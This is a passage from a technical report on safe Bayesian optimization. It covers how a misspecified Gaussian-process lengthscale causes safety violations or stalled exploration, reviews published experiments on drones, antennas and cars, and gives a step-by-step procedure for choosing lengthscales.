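A log of trials helps to separate these cases from a run that has reached the real edge of the safe region.

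| Outcome | Inputs tried | Values measured at the border | Expanders left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow expansion | New inputs, each slightly further out | Well above h | Yes |
| Complete stall | The starting inputs, repeated | Well above h | None |
| Poor optimum in a small region | Border inputs, then repeats near the best one | Well above h | None |
| True edge reached | Border inputs, then repeats near the best one | Close to h | None with a wide interval |

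Berkenkamp and colleagues describe three stages in a healthy run. The first trials cluster around the initial setting, the next are widely spaced and expand the safe set, and the last search finely around the best candidates. In a stalled run, all the trials stay clustered around the initial setting.

Repeated sampling at the border also happens at a true edge, so it is not a useful sign that the lengthscale is too short. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes a purely exploratory rule that samples near the border until the safe set stops growing, then continues there until very little uncertainty is left. The paper also shows that a rule designed only to find the optimum can stop expanding early, once the optimum no longer seems likely to be near the border. High border values can therefore come from the selection rule instead of the lengthscale. The list of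 expanders shows which is the cause. If expanders remain and the algorithm does not sample them, the cause is the selection rule.

The values measured at the border are more informative, but not conclusive. If the last certified input has a value of 0.66 and the threshold is 0, the lengthscale may be too short, or the function may drop sharply just beyond that input, as the quadrotor's score did. A user can recompute the safe set under a longer ℓ without running a trial. If the set grows, the original lengthscale was limiting it, but this does not show that the additional inputs are safe.

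### What a short lengthscale costs in trials

Covering a d-dimensional unit cube with cells of width ℓ takes about ℓ^(−d) cells. For ℓ = 0.2, that is 5 cells in one dimension and 3,125 in five. For the squared-exponential kernel, the upper bound on the information gain γₜ is also proportional to ℓ^(−d), so halving ℓ multiplies the bound by 2^d, which is 2 for d = 1 and 32 for d = 5.

In their paper on unknown hyperparameters, Berkenkamp and colleagues derive a bound for Matérn kernels that grows faster, as ℓ^(−(2ν+d)). With ν = 3/2 and d = 5, halving ℓ multiplies this bound by 256. Ziomek and colleagues later derived a Matérn bound that grows only as ℓ^(−d), which brings the factor back to 32.

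The quadrotor paper connects information gain to the number of trials. For the Lipschitz version of the algorithm and a single function, in the notation used here, the recommendation is within ε of the best safely reachable value once

t/(βₜ²γₜ) ≥ C(N + 1)/ε².

N is the number of safely reachable inputs on the grid, and C depends only on the noise. The number of trials that suffices is thus roughly proportional to β²γ. If β stays the same, halving ℓ multiplies that number by about 2^d. If β has to rise as well, for the reason given below, the factor can approach 4^d:

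| Change in ℓ | d = 1, β unchanged | d = 1, β raised | d = 5, β unchanged | d = 5, β raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long | 2 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |
| One fifth as long | 5 | 25 | 3,125 | about 9.8 million |

These factors apply to a worst-case guarantee, and actual runs usually need far fewer trials than it allows. N also matters, and refining the grid to avoid a stall increases it. Halving the spacing in five dimensions multiplies N by about 32.

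In five dimensions with a short ℓ, a realistic budget may be too small for the guarantee to apply at all. While the trials are further apart than the lengthscale, each one is almost independent of the others and adds about ½ ln(1 + 1/λ) to the information gain, or 0.35 for λ = 1. γₜ then grows in proportion to t, so t/(βₜ²γₜ) does not grow. The ratio starts to rise only when the trials are close enough together to be correlated, which may take thousands of trials. Fiedler and colleagues note more generally that SafeOpt's exploration guarantee depends on the kernel and is empty if the information gain grows too quickly.

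### Why shorter is not automatically safer

Shortening ℓ can invalidate the confidence bound by raising a function's norm above B. The main argument for treating a short lengthscale as the safe choice is that shortening ℓ never removes a function from the squared-exponential kernel's space, but this does not limit the function's norm.

The size of the increase comes from Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, which analyses optimization from noise-free measurements. Bull's Lemma 4 states that if f belongs to the space for lengthscales ℓ₁, …, ℓ_d, it also belongs to the space for any shorter lengthscales ℓ₁′, …, ℓ_d′, and that

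‖f‖²_ℓ′ ≤ (ℓ₁/ℓ₁′) · … · (ℓ_d/ℓ_d′) · ‖f‖²_ℓ.

Halving every lengthscale can increase the squared norm by a factor of up to 2^d, where d is the number of dimensions. The norm can therefore grow by a factor of up to 2^(d/2), which is about 1.4 in one dimension and 5.7 in five.

The proof uses the frequency formula for the norm from the previous section. A shorter lengthscale moves some of the kernel's weight from low frequencies to high ones. When the weight never increases with frequency, as in the squared-exponential and Matérn kernels, no frequency's weight falls by more than the factor in the lemma. A slowly varying function has nearly all its energy at low frequencies, so its norm increases by almost as much as the lemma allows.

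For the example function, the squared norm has an exact form. With ℓ < √2 it equals

[1.1² + 0.74² − 2·1.1·0.74·exp(−4/(4 − 2ℓ²))] / (ℓ√(2 − ℓ²)).

At ℓ = 1 this gives a norm of 1.24, as before. At ℓ = 0.2 the numerator is 1.171 and the denominator is 0.28, so the squared norm is 4.18 and the norm is 2.04, just above the assumed B = 2. The confidence bound's conditions hold for this function when ℓ is between about 0.21 and 1.38, so ℓ = 0.2 and ℓ = 4 are both misspecified in the sense defined earlier.

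The rule certified inputs with true values as low as −0.55 at ℓ = 4, which is too long, but no lower than about 0.97 at ℓ = 0.2, which is too short. When the learner has one noise-free measurement and the threshold is no lower than the prior mean, shortening ℓ with β unchanged can only shrink the certified region, so the smaller region is safe if the original was.

That argument does not hold if h lies more than β prior standard deviations below the prior mean. The rule then certifies every input about which the model has no information, and with a short lengthscale that is most of the domain. A function that went below h at such an input would have a norm above β under any lengthscale, so the underlying error would be in B. A short lengthscale also does not help when the function has a jump. The quadrotor crashed under settings that were conservative enough to slow the search.

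### Restoring the guarantee slows exploration again

A user who shortens ℓ must raise B to keep the formal guarantee. The exact norm of 2.04 cannot be used in practice, because computing it requires knowing f. Someone who trusts B = 2 at ℓ = 1 can only apply the worst case of Bull's lemma, which gives B = 2√5 = 4.47 at ℓ = 0.2. The table shows the effect on the radius that one noise-free measurement of y = 1 certifies.

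| ℓ | Actual norm of f | Radius with B = 2 | B from Bull's lemma | Radius with that B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 0.47 | 2.00 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 0.24 | 2.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 2.04 | 0.094 | 4.47 | 0.044 |
| 0.1 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 6.32 | 0.016 |

The radius is roughly ℓy/B. Keeping the guarantee as ℓ shortens requires B to grow as ℓ^(−d/2), so the radius shrinks as ℓ^(1+d/2). Dividing ℓ by five in one dimension, or by two in five dimensions, therefore divides the radius by about 11. Fiedler and colleagues warn that a norm bound set far too high can leave SafeOpt unable to explore further, and choosing a cautiously short ℓ with the matching B leads in that direction.

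Raising B by this factor does less harm in ordinary optimization. Ziomek and colleagues observe that it does not worsen the growth rate of the long-run regret bound, since the information gain already grows at least as fast. (Berkenkamp and colleagues also rely on Bull's lemma when they shorten the lengthscale over time.) But a larger B restricts a safe learner from the first trial, because B determines how far the first measurement can extend the safe set.

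## Measured violations and lost progress under wrong lengthscales

Fiedler and colleagues measured how often a wrong lengthscale causes an unsafe trial or a stall. They tested many functions with noisy measurements and kept every other setting correct. A single function with noise-free measurements can show how these failures happen, but not how often they do.

### A lengthscale four times too long or five times too short

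They built 100 random functions on the interval from 0 to 1. Each was a sum of Matérn kernel bumps with random centres and weights, scaled to an RKHS norm of exactly 10. They could therefore give the algorithm the true norm as B, which no real user could do. They ran the algorithm 10,000 times on each function with fresh noise, so only the noise was random, as in the guarantee. Each run lasted 20 trials because trials on real hardware are expensive.

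Each function's threshold was 0.2 standard deviations below its mean. If the function's values were normally distributed, about 42 percent of the interval would be unsafe. Each run started from one safe input in the same safe stretch as the function's maximum, so the learner could reach the maximum without crossing an unsafe region.

The algorithm was the original SafeOpt with the Lipschitz rule, and its slope limit L was 10 percent above the steepest slope on a fine grid. Instead of fixing β at 2, Fiedler and colleagues computed

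β = B + (R/√λ)·√(2 ln(det(I + Kₜ/λ)/δ))

after every trial, with δ = 0.01. Kₜ is again the covariance table of the inputs tried so far. With their settings (R = λ = 0.01), β stays between 10 and 12, at least five times the usual value of 2. Under the correct lengthscale, at most 1 percent of the runs on any function should contain a violation.

They then gave the GP a lengthscale four times longer than that of the kernel that generated the functions. They report violations in 12.57 percent of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 percent) for the worst function. The two figures cannot both be right, because an average over functions cannot exceed the value for the worst one. The journal version repeats both numbers from the preprint by Fiedler and colleagues, so comparing the versions does not show which is wrong. The average might leave out runs that failed to start, but the text describes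 it as a share of all runs.

The 12.57 percent average is therefore unreliable as a typical rate, but the safety conclusion holds if either figure is correct. If the average is correct, at least one function had violations in at least 12.57 percent of its runs. If the worst-case count is correct, one function had violations in 9.43 percent of its runs. Both figures are more than nine times the permitted rate.

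These violations occurred even though the algorithm had the true norm, a wide margin and a correct slope limit. But that norm was for the original lengthscale. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, a fourfold error in ℓ can multiply the norm by up to 8, so restoring the guarantee could require a B as high as 80. The slope limit did not prevent the violations because the Lipschitz rule still starts from the GP's lower bounds.

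The long lengthscale did not buy faster progress in return. Fiedler and colleagues measured progress as the recommended input's height above the threshold, divided by the height of the best value above the threshold. By this measure, SafeOpt appeared to lose more from the long lengthscale than LoSBO did. (LoSBO is their variant that extends the safe set only from measured values.)

In the opposite test, the GP's lengthscale was 0.2 times the correct one. Both algorithms lost more progress than under the long lengthscale. Fiedler and colleagues show this loss as curves and do not mention any violations. B = 10 may have been too small here as well, because in one dimension dividing ℓ by five can raise the norm by a factor of up to √5.

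A third test kept the lengthscale correct but used the wrong kernel family, with a squared-exponential GP modelling functions built from Matérn bumps. Those functions lie outside the squared-exponential kernel's RKHS, so no finite B is valid for them, yet the progress curves hardly changed. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the correct lengthscale mattered more than the correct family. Knowing that an assumption is violated is therefore not enough to predict how much trouble it will cause.

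### What a wrong β or B costs

Fiedler and colleagues also kept the lengthscale correct and varied β and B. They used 100 functions with norm 10 under a squared-exponential kernel, again with 10,000 runs per function, but with two safe starting inputs. The results indicate roughly how much harm a wrong lengthscale can do, because it does that harm by making the assumed B too small.

| | SafeOpt, β = 2 | SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | LoSBO, β = 2 |
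|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with violations, average | 3.95% | 0.859% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs with violations, worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs that never started | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% | 0.018% |
| Final performance | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% | 90.90% |

Violation rates varied widely between functions. With B = 2.5, the worst function had violations about 16 times as often as the average one. In a separate test of the intervals, Fiedler and colleagues drew 10,000 random data sets of 100 measurements for each of 100 functions and checked whether the β = 2 interval contained the whole function. It failed on an average of 2,727 data sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882. A spread that large means the interval fails almost always for some functions and almost never for others. An engineer working with a single function cannot tell in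 advance which kind it is.

Failed intervals are also much more common than unsafe trials. An interval can miss the function by being too low, or in a place where the function is far above the threshold, and neither puts a trial at risk. (The two experiments used different data, so the rates are only roughly comparable.)

The runs that never started are the price of caution. Before SafeOpt can certify a new input, the lower bound at a starting input must exceed the threshold by at least L times the distance to the nearest candidate. With λ = 0.01, one measurement leaves a posterior standard deviation of about 0.1 at the measured input. The margin there is then:

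- 0.2 with β fixed at 2
- at least 0.25 with B = 2.5
- at least 1.0 with B = 10
- at least 2.0 with B = 20

A starting input that clears the threshold by 0.8 can therefore certify sufficiently close neighbours in the first two cases but not in the last two. Repeated measurements shrink the margin but use up a budget of 20 trials. With B set to the true norm of 10, 30.40 percent of runs failed to start, and doubling B as a precaution raised this to 68.34 percent. In those runs, the absence of violations is weak evidence of the model's quality because the learner never left its starting inputs.

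Final performance fell much less, from 82.45 to 76.69 percent, probably because of the starting inputs. If the runs began in the same safe stretch as the maximum, as in the lengthscale tests, even a run that made no progress could score fairly well. A user who starts from a mediocre setting would lose more.

LoSBO had no violations, almost every run started, and its final performance was the highest. Its β of 2 affects only which certified input it tries next. But it was given a known limit on the noise and a slope limit calculated from the function it was exploring. The comparison shows how much reliable knowledge of the slope helps, without establishing that a user can obtain it.

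### A long lengthscale with no slope limit

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, tested SafeOpt without a Lipschitz constant. They built the safety function from kernel bumps of the form exp(−r²/1.62), or ℓ = 0.9 in this report's notation. Their misspecified model used exp(−r²/14.58), or ℓ = 2.7, which is three times too long. They call this a smaller bandwidth, but their bandwidth parameter multiplies r², so a smaller value means a longer lengthscale.

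The correctly specified version of SafeOpt made no unsafe trials when safety measurements were noise-free and B equaled the true norm under the correct kernel. With the long lengthscale, an average of more than 30 percent of SafeOpt's trials up to trial 25 were unsafe across 1,000 experiments, or more than seven per run. The share fell below 30 percent later in the 50-trial runs.

The reported settings show how quickly this can go wrong. The run starts at x = 0, where the safety function equals 0.946, with a threshold of 0 and B = 1.69. Given the weights and centres of the bumps, the nearest unsafe inputs are about 2.4 away on either side, which is 2.7 true lengthscales but only 0.9 of an assumed one. After the first measurement, the GP-only rule certifies a radius of 1.4, which is still safe. If the learner next tries x = 1.4, it measures about 0.90 (with the function scaled to match the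 reported starting value). Because the two values are nearly equal, the rule then certifies inputs up to about x = 3.0, where the true value is about −0.46.

Raising B did not reliably solve the problem. In a noisy version with 25 trials per run, Zhang and colleagues set B to ten times the true norm, but SafeOpt still missed its safety target with the long lengthscale unless the noise variance was at least 0.1. No B is theoretically guaranteed to work here, because a Gaussian bump of lengthscale 0.9 lies outside the squared-exponential kernel's RKHS once the assumed lengthscale reaches 1.27. Noise helped because it widened the intervals and made SafeOpt more conservative.

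Their own method counts unsafe trials as they happen and widens the margin when the count gets too high. It kept the share of unsafe trials below each target they set, whatever the lengthscale. However, it has to make some unsafe trials to learn, so it suits problems such as film recommendation, which they also tested, better than flying a drone.

### Longer lengthscales in antenna tuning

The functions in these tests had a correct lengthscale by construction. Castell Blasco and Bouton instead compared ℓ = 1 with ℓ = 4 on simulated mobile networks, where nobody knows the right value. The 15 networks combined five city maps with three traffic levels. They started each optimization from ten different safe settings, with 60 trials per run.

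Increasing ℓ fourfold, to 4, improved the results for antenna tilt but made them slightly worse for beamwidth, in the same networks and with the same software. Castell Blasco and Bouton explain that throughput varies smoothly with tilt, so the longer lengthscale modeled it better, whereas performance varies a great deal with beamwidth. An engineer who tunes both parameters at once therefore needs a separate lengthscale for each.

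Castell Blasco and Bouton do not count unsafe settings, so their results are evidence only about progress. Better progress with a longer lengthscale does not show that the search was safe, because an algorithm can also find good settings faster by trying ones it should have avoided. In some of Zhang and colleagues' tests, SafeOpt with the long lengthscale found better values than their own method but violated the safety requirement.

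### A study with no violations

Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, tuned the steering controller of a self-driving car. One constraint kept the car within 2 metres of its planned path, and the other limited how fast it could rotate after a simulated sideways disturbance. In simulation, they compared SafeOpt for multiple constraints with an extension of LoSBO, tuning one, two or three parameters with 100 runs for each experiment. Neither algorithm violated a constraint.

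This is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. Menn and colleagues did not test SafeOpt with a deliberately wrong lengthscale. They used a Matérn kernel with ℓ = 0.2 on parameters scaled to the range from 0 to 1, and that value may have suited this controller. Zero violations in 100 independent runs is also compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3 percent. All runs started from the same controller on the same simulated track, so they cover one set of functions, and in Fiedler and colleagues' tests the risk depended mostly on the function.

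They did measure how re-estimating the lengthscale affects progress when it cannot affect safety. In their LoSBO variant, refitting the GP during the run made the final results more variable. Refitting worsened performance when the algorithm waited for each result before choosing the next setting, but helped slightly with two parameters when the algorithm chose the next setting while the previous trial was still running. So even apart from safety, fitting a lengthscale to a few trials did not clearly improve on a fixed value.

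### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because Fiedler and colleagues count runs with at least one violation, while Zhang and colleagues count unsafe trials. If every trial had an independent 1 percent chance of being unsafe, 18 percent of 20-trial runs and 45 percent of 60-trial runs would contain a violation. Real violations are not independent, because they tend to come while the safe set is growing and because an unsafe measurement corrects the model nearby. This may be why the share of unsafe trials fell later in Zhang and colleagues' runs.

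The position of the threshold matters at least as much, because an overconfident lower bound does no harm where the function is safe. Fiedler and colleagues set their thresholds so that a substantial part of every function was unsafe, since the test would otherwise have been trivial. Zhang and colleagues' function drops below the threshold on both sides of the starting point. In the car study, engineers chose each parameter's range from experience with the controller, which may have excluded many dangerous settings before the first trial.

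Whether a lengthscale is right depends on its ratio to the distance over which the function varies, so a lengthscale of 4 can be right for tilt and wrong for beamwidth. That ratio was known only in the two synthetic studies. For the antennas and the car, a good result could mean either that the algorithm tolerates a wrong lengthscale or that the lengthscale was right.

The slope limit L probably explains part of the gap between the two synthetic studies. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt with a correct L, which limited how far each false lower bound could extend the safe set. Zhang and colleagues ran it without L and had much higher violation rates, even though their lengthscale was three times too long instead of four. But the studies also differed in kernel, noise, β and threshold, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of L. None of these papers tests both certification rules on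 the same functions with the same wrong lengthscale, which would isolate it. Robotics engineers mostly use the rule without L, so their violation rates may well be higher than those Fiedler and colleagues report.

### How little of the evidence comes from hardware

Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 papers that used Bayesian optimization to tune controllers on real hardware. In discussing safe methods, they cite only one report of violations caused by wrong GP hyperparameters, by Wischnewski and colleagues in 2019. That study, on an autonomous race car, tuned a single parameter that scaled the accelerations the car's planner would allow. Menn and colleagues also mention that the 2019 study reported some safety violations.

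Neither account gives the number of violations, the size of the error or the hyperparameter at fault. Stenger and colleagues also list the race-car work among those that used β = 2 and a short, fixed Matérn lengthscale, so it is weak evidence that a long lengthscale causes accidents on real machines. The short lengthscale may not have been short enough, or another setting may have been wrong. Stenger and colleagues present the race-car report as a reason that many papers on safe optimization report fixed hyperparameters, but their examples include papers from 2016 and 2017, so it cannot be the whole reason. They add that it is not always clear how to choose these values for an unknown system.

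The quadrotor crash that Berkenkamp and colleagues describe is better documented, but an abrupt drop in the score caused it, and no lengthscale would have represented that drop correctly. Menn and colleagues tested only the LoSBO variant on a real car, an Opel Astra, in 15 trials with one parameter and 13 with three. No trial violated a constraint, and the best settings improved on the starting ones by 70 and 28 percent, respectively. LoSBO's safe set does not depend on the lengthscale, so these tests cannot show the effect of a wrong one.

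None of these hardware experiments deliberately varied the lengthscale, which is understandable because a wrong value can wreck the machine. The measured violation rates come from one-dimensional synthetic functions, but engineers often tune several parameters at once. In higher dimensions, the same relative error in ℓ can increase a function's norm much more, and the model can extrapolate wrongly in more directions.

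## Choosing a lengthscale before the first experiment

In ordinary Bayesian optimization, a user can put off choosing the lengthscale. For controller tuning without safety limits, Stenger and colleagues recommend starting with about d + 4 trials spread over the whole range of settings, where d is the number of inputs, and re-estimating the hyperparameters as results come in. A safe learner cannot start this way, because many of those trials could be unsafe. It often starts from a single input known to be safe, and the lengthscale determines which inputs it may try second.

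Estimating ℓ from that one measurement does not help. The usual estimate combines the data with a user-supplied prior distribution over lengthscales. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) shows that after one measurement the estimate is the prior's most likely value, so the choice of prior determines ℓ. Later estimates use more data, but all of it comes from the safe region and can favour a lengthscale that is too long. Menn and colleagues note that fitting hyperparameters during SafeOpt runs led to safety violations in two earlier applications.

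The user therefore has to get ℓ from somewhere else: engineering knowledge or a simulator, a known slope limit, or data from related tasks.

### Engineering knowledge and simulators

Most safe tuning studies fix the lengthscale ℓ in advance. According to Stenger and colleagues, the most common choice is a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 and a short lengthscale. Engineers usually first scale each input to run from 0 to 1, so ℓ = 0.2 is a fifth of the permitted range.

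With a simulator, the user can test a candidate ℓ directly. The user evaluates the simulated constraint at a set of inputs to get a list of values y, then computes √(yᵀK⁻¹y), where K is the table of kernel values between those inputs. This is the smallest norm that any function passing through the values can have. If it exceeds B, the candidate is misspecified for the simulated system. If it does not, the true norm may still exceed B, because the function can vary more sharply between the chosen inputs.

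A simulator can also leave out whatever makes the real system dangerous. A simulation of the quadrotor without realistic sensor noise would probably have shown the score varying smoothly even into the settings that caused the crash.

The scale of the outputs matters as much as ℓ. The kernel used so far has a prior variance of 1, but in practice the user also sets a variance s², which multiplies the kernel. Stenger and colleagues recommend rescaling measurements to zero mean and unit standard deviation. This is sensible when the measurements cover the whole domain, but it can be dangerous when there are only a few, all from safe settings. The earlier example function had values of 0.94 and 1.00 at its first two inputs, so after rescaling, the threshold of 0 lies more than 20 standard deviations below the mean. The GP-only rule with β = 2 and s = 1 then certifies the whole domain as safe, whatever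 the lengthscale. The variance has to reflect how much the constraint could vary over all permitted settings, including untried ones.

### Checking the lengthscale against a slope limit

Engineers often know more about slopes than about lengthscales. Under a squared-exponential kernel the model permits slopes up to B/ℓ, so a function with slopes up to L requires

B/ℓ ≥ L, or equivalently ℓ ≤ B/L.

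For Matérn kernels, the same argument gives a limit of 1.29·B/ℓ for ν = 5/2 and 1.73·B/ℓ for ν = 3/2. A variance of s² multiplies each limit by s. (The exponential kernel permits any slope, so the check cannot rule out any ℓ there.)

Menn and colleagues' simulated car provides realistic numbers. They used a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 and ℓ = 0.2 for both constraints. The kernel variance was 1 for the distance from the planned path and 0.2 for the rotation rate. Their method does not need a norm bound, so we assume B = 2.

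| Constraint | Slope limit L | Steepest slope permitted at ℓ = 0.2 | Longest ℓ that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from path | 10 | 12.9 | 0.26 |
| Rotation rate | 3 | 5.8 | 0.38 |

Both constraints pass at ℓ = 0.2 but would fail at ℓ = 0.4. The rotation-rate constraint would also fail at ℓ = 0.2 if the 0.2 given for the rotation rate were a standard deviation instead of a variance, because the model would then permit a slope of only 2.6.

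The check is only as reliable as the estimate of L. Menn and colleagues estimated L for the simulation from a grid of points and knowledge of the controller. For the real car, they relied on expert knowledge and what they had learned in simulation. Their value of L for the distance from the path was 4 when they tuned one parameter and 10 when they tuned three, which lowers the longest acceptable ℓ from 0.65 to 0.26.

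Slopes computed between grid points are never steeper than the function's steepest slope, so a coarse grid underestimates L. For the example function, points at 0, 1 and 2 give a steepest slope of 0.81, while the true value is 1.12. With B = 2, using 0.81 would raise the upper limit on ℓ from 1.79 to 2.47.

If L is correct, a lengthscale that fails the check is too long, because a function steeper than B/ℓ must have a norm above B. If L is an overestimate, failing does not prove that ℓ is wrong. Some lengthscales that are too long still pass. With the correct L, the example function passes at every ℓ up to 1.79, although its norm exceeds B once ℓ reaches about 1.38. Checking the curvature limit as well lowers the largest passing ℓ to 1.57, which is still too high.

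The slope check depends only on the function's steepest slope, whereas the norm accumulates over the whole domain. For example, a sum of nine kernel bumps of height 1, spaced many lengthscales apart, has a steepest slope of 0.61/ℓ, less than a third of the 2/ℓ that B = 2 permits. But the bumps' squared norms add up, so the function has a norm of 3 and B = 2 is too small. With more input dimensions, the domain has room for many more such bumps.

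### Learning the lengthscale from earlier tasks

If someone has already tuned similar systems, the old measurements can show which lengthscales would have given reliable predictions. Rothfuss and colleagues turned this idea into a search over pairs of lengthscale and variance. They score each pair in three steps:

1. **Replay the old runs.** For each earlier task, give the GP only the first t measurements and have it predict the rest. Repeat this for every t.
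2. **Measure calibration.** A model is calibrated if its intervals contain at least as many measurements as they should: at least 90 percent for a 90 percent interval, for example. Rothfuss and colleagues check 20 confidence levels between 80 and 100 percent and record the share of levels that pass. A pair qualifies only if every level passes in every replay.
3. **Measure sharpness.** Very wide intervals are always calibrated but useless, so they also compute the average predicted standard deviation. Among the qualifying pairs, the best is the one with the smallest average.

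Each score requires fitting the GP many times, so testing a fine grid of pairs would be slow. Rothfuss and colleagues test fewer pairs by using the fact that a shorter lengthscale or a larger variance makes the intervals wider. Suppose ℓ = 0.3 with a variance of 1 qualifies. Every pair with a shorter ℓ and a larger variance would also qualify but give wider intervals, so the search can discard those pairs. If ℓ = 0.5 with a variance of 1 fails, the search can also discard every pair with a longer ℓ and a smaller variance. It then tests a pair in the largest remaining gap between the two discarded regions and repeats the process.

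The shortcut needs at most 243 tests to locate the best pair to within 1/32 of the search range, compared with 1,089 for a grid. On the robot problem, 20 tests came very close to the best pair. One assumption behind the shortcut, that calibration worsens as ℓ grows, is only a rule of thumb. It nearly always holds, provided the variance is at least as large as that of the measurements.

The first stage searches for a lengthscale separately for the objective and the constraint. The second stage uses the old data to train neural networks that supply the GP's mean and kernel. The training pulls this learned model towards the plain GP from the first stage wherever data is scarce, so a first-stage lengthscale that makes the plain GP overconfident would probably make the final model unsafe too.

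The method was tested on two families of synthetic functions with two inputs and on a high-precision linear robot for inspecting silicon wafers. On the robot, the algorithm tuned three controller gains to reduce position error, with a constraint on the highest vibration frequency to prevent damage. Each movement size, from 10 micrometres to 10 millimetres, counted as a separate task. The old data came from cautious SafeOpt runs and contained only safe measurements, as real records usually would.

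In a test on the robot problem, a safe optimizer ran for 200 iterations with each pair on a grid. Every pair that met the calibration requirement produced a run without violations. The main experiments also had no violations on the synthetic functions, the simulated robot or the real robot. The learned models reached good settings faster than a plain GP that used the lengthscale and variance from the search.

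The evidence for safety is encouraging but limited. Rothfuss and colleagues used at least four new tasks per problem, with five runs on each. Zero violations in 20 independent runs would still be compatible with a true violation rate of up to 14 percent, and runs on the same task are not independent. Because the plain GP also used the lengthscale from the search, the main comparison does not show whether the search is safer than an engineer's cautious guess.

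The method also needs a lot of data. The robot search drew on 8,000 measurements, 400 from each of 20 earlier tasks. Rothfuss and colleagues warn that the method may fail to ensure safety if there is too little data or if the new task differs systematically from the old ones. The old runs also never entered the unsafe region, so replaying them cannot test predictions there. The replays do test extrapolation to some extent, since later trials often lie further out than earlier ones. But the calibration score gives a measurement far above the threshold the same weight as one right at the edge.

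Papers define the lengthscale differently, so a published value needs checking before reuse. Rothfuss and colleagues write the squared-exponential kernel as exp(−r²/l²) rather than exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)), so their l equals √2·ℓ. Using l as ℓ makes the lengthscale 41 percent too long, and no norm bound B is then valid for a Gaussian bump of width ℓ.

### Why advice for high dimensions favours long lengthscales

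Some published advice for problems with many inputs instead favours longer lengthscales. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, recommend a prior whose lengthscales grow with √d, where d is the number of inputs. Stenger and colleagues cite that paper and a 2025 paper by Xu and colleagues as evidence that favouring longer lengthscales works well in practice.

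In a unit cube, the typical distance between two random points grows like √d. If ℓ stays at 0.5, two points that far apart in 24 dimensions have a correlation of about 0.0003. Hvarfner and colleagues found that even 5,000 measurements then give almost no information about the rest of the cube. The most likely lengthscale under their prior is about 0.2·√d, which keeps the typical correlation near 0.14 in any number of dimensions.

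With this change, a standard optimizer matched or beat specialized methods on most of the test problems, which had up to 6,392 inputs. In *BO-Arena*, Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026) confirmed how much the prior matters by putting it into a rival algorithm, which generally improved the results. But both papers test ordinary optimization, in which the algorithm may try any input, and *BO-Arena* leaves constrained problems to future work.

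If the lengthscale for an objective is too long, the optimizer wastes some trials on poor points, then uses the low measurements to correct the model. Hvarfner and colleagues' prior assumes that each input variable has a fairly small effect, yet it also did well on functions where only a few variables mattered, because the optimizer quickly identified them from its measurements. With a safety constraint, the trial that reveals a variable's large effect may also be the one that causes damage.

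We can calculate how far a safe learner could go under the prior. Suppose it uses the GP-only rule with a squared-exponential kernel, h = 0 and β = 2, has one noise-free measurement of 1, and sets ℓ to the prior's most likely value.

| Inputs | Most likely ℓ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 124 | 2.28 | 1.08 |

Each input runs from 0 to 1, so a radius of 0.5 around the centre of the cube covers the full range of any single input. The radius reaches 0.5 at 27 inputs. With 27 or more inputs, one good measurement at the centre certifies every value of any one controller gain, as long as the other gains stay at the centre, even though many controllers become unstable when just one gain is too high.

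In high dimensions, the safe set may barely grow if the lengthscale is short. A long lengthscale lets the algorithm certify more inputs, but it provides no new evidence that they are safe.

The objective and each constraint should have separate GPs with separate lengthscales, because the functions may vary over different distances and errors in them have different consequences. If the algorithm selects trials only from the safe set, a wrong lengthscale for the objective can waste trials but cannot make the algorithm classify an unsafe input as safe. The user can therefore give the objective a long lengthscale and refit it during the run, while keeping each constraint's lengthscale short and fixed.

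When one function is both objective and constraint, as in the original SafeOpt problem, the user can still fit two GPs to the same measurements, using a cautious one to certify inputs as safe and the other to choose among them.

### A procedure for practitioners

1. **Fix the scales.** Scale each input to run from 0 to 1. Keep the constraint in fixed units, and choose its prior mean and variance from its plausible range over all permitted settings. Do not rescale it using the starting measurements.
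2. **Estimate a slope limit for each constraint.** Use physics, a simulator or both, with a fine grid and some margin. If the constraint could jump, as when a controller suddenly becomes unstable, no lengthscale will make it safe to explore up to the jump. Narrow the permitted range or add a constraint that gives earlier warning, as the limit on rotation speed did for the quadrotor.
3. **Calculate the longest ℓ that passes the slope check.** Use the limit for the chosen kernel, and start well below the result, because passing is not sufficient. If a simulator is available, also compute the smallest norm of its values and compare it with B.
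4. **Replay old data, if there is any.** Check whether the intervals would have contained the later measurements in earlier runs. If this suggests a longer ℓ than step 3, keep the shorter one. The old runs may never have come near the danger.
5. **Preview the first step.** Compute the safe set that the starting measurements would produce, without running a trial. If it includes settings that an experienced engineer would refuse to try, shorten ℓ. If it includes nothing new, try a finer grid before a longer ℓ.
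6. **Write down the choice.** Record the kernel formula, ℓ, the variance, the noise level, β, B, L and the source of each. Without the formula, nobody can later tell ℓ from √2·ℓ.
7. **Log predictions before each trial.** Save the predicted mean and the lower and upper bounds for every constraint, then the measured value and the size of the new safe set.

Three signs in this log suggest that ℓ is too long:

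- A measurement falls below its predicted lower bound by more than noise can explain.
- Two measurements differ by more than the permitted slope times their distance, after allowing for noise.
- The smallest norm consistent with the measurements approaches B.

These signs can come late. In the earlier example with ℓ = 4, the smallest norm exceeded B only after an unsafe trial. If any of them appears, the user should stop and recompute the safe set with a shorter ℓ before trying another input. If instead the safe set stops growing while values at its border are still well above h, ℓ may be too short.

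## Shortening the lengthscale over time to guarantee convergence

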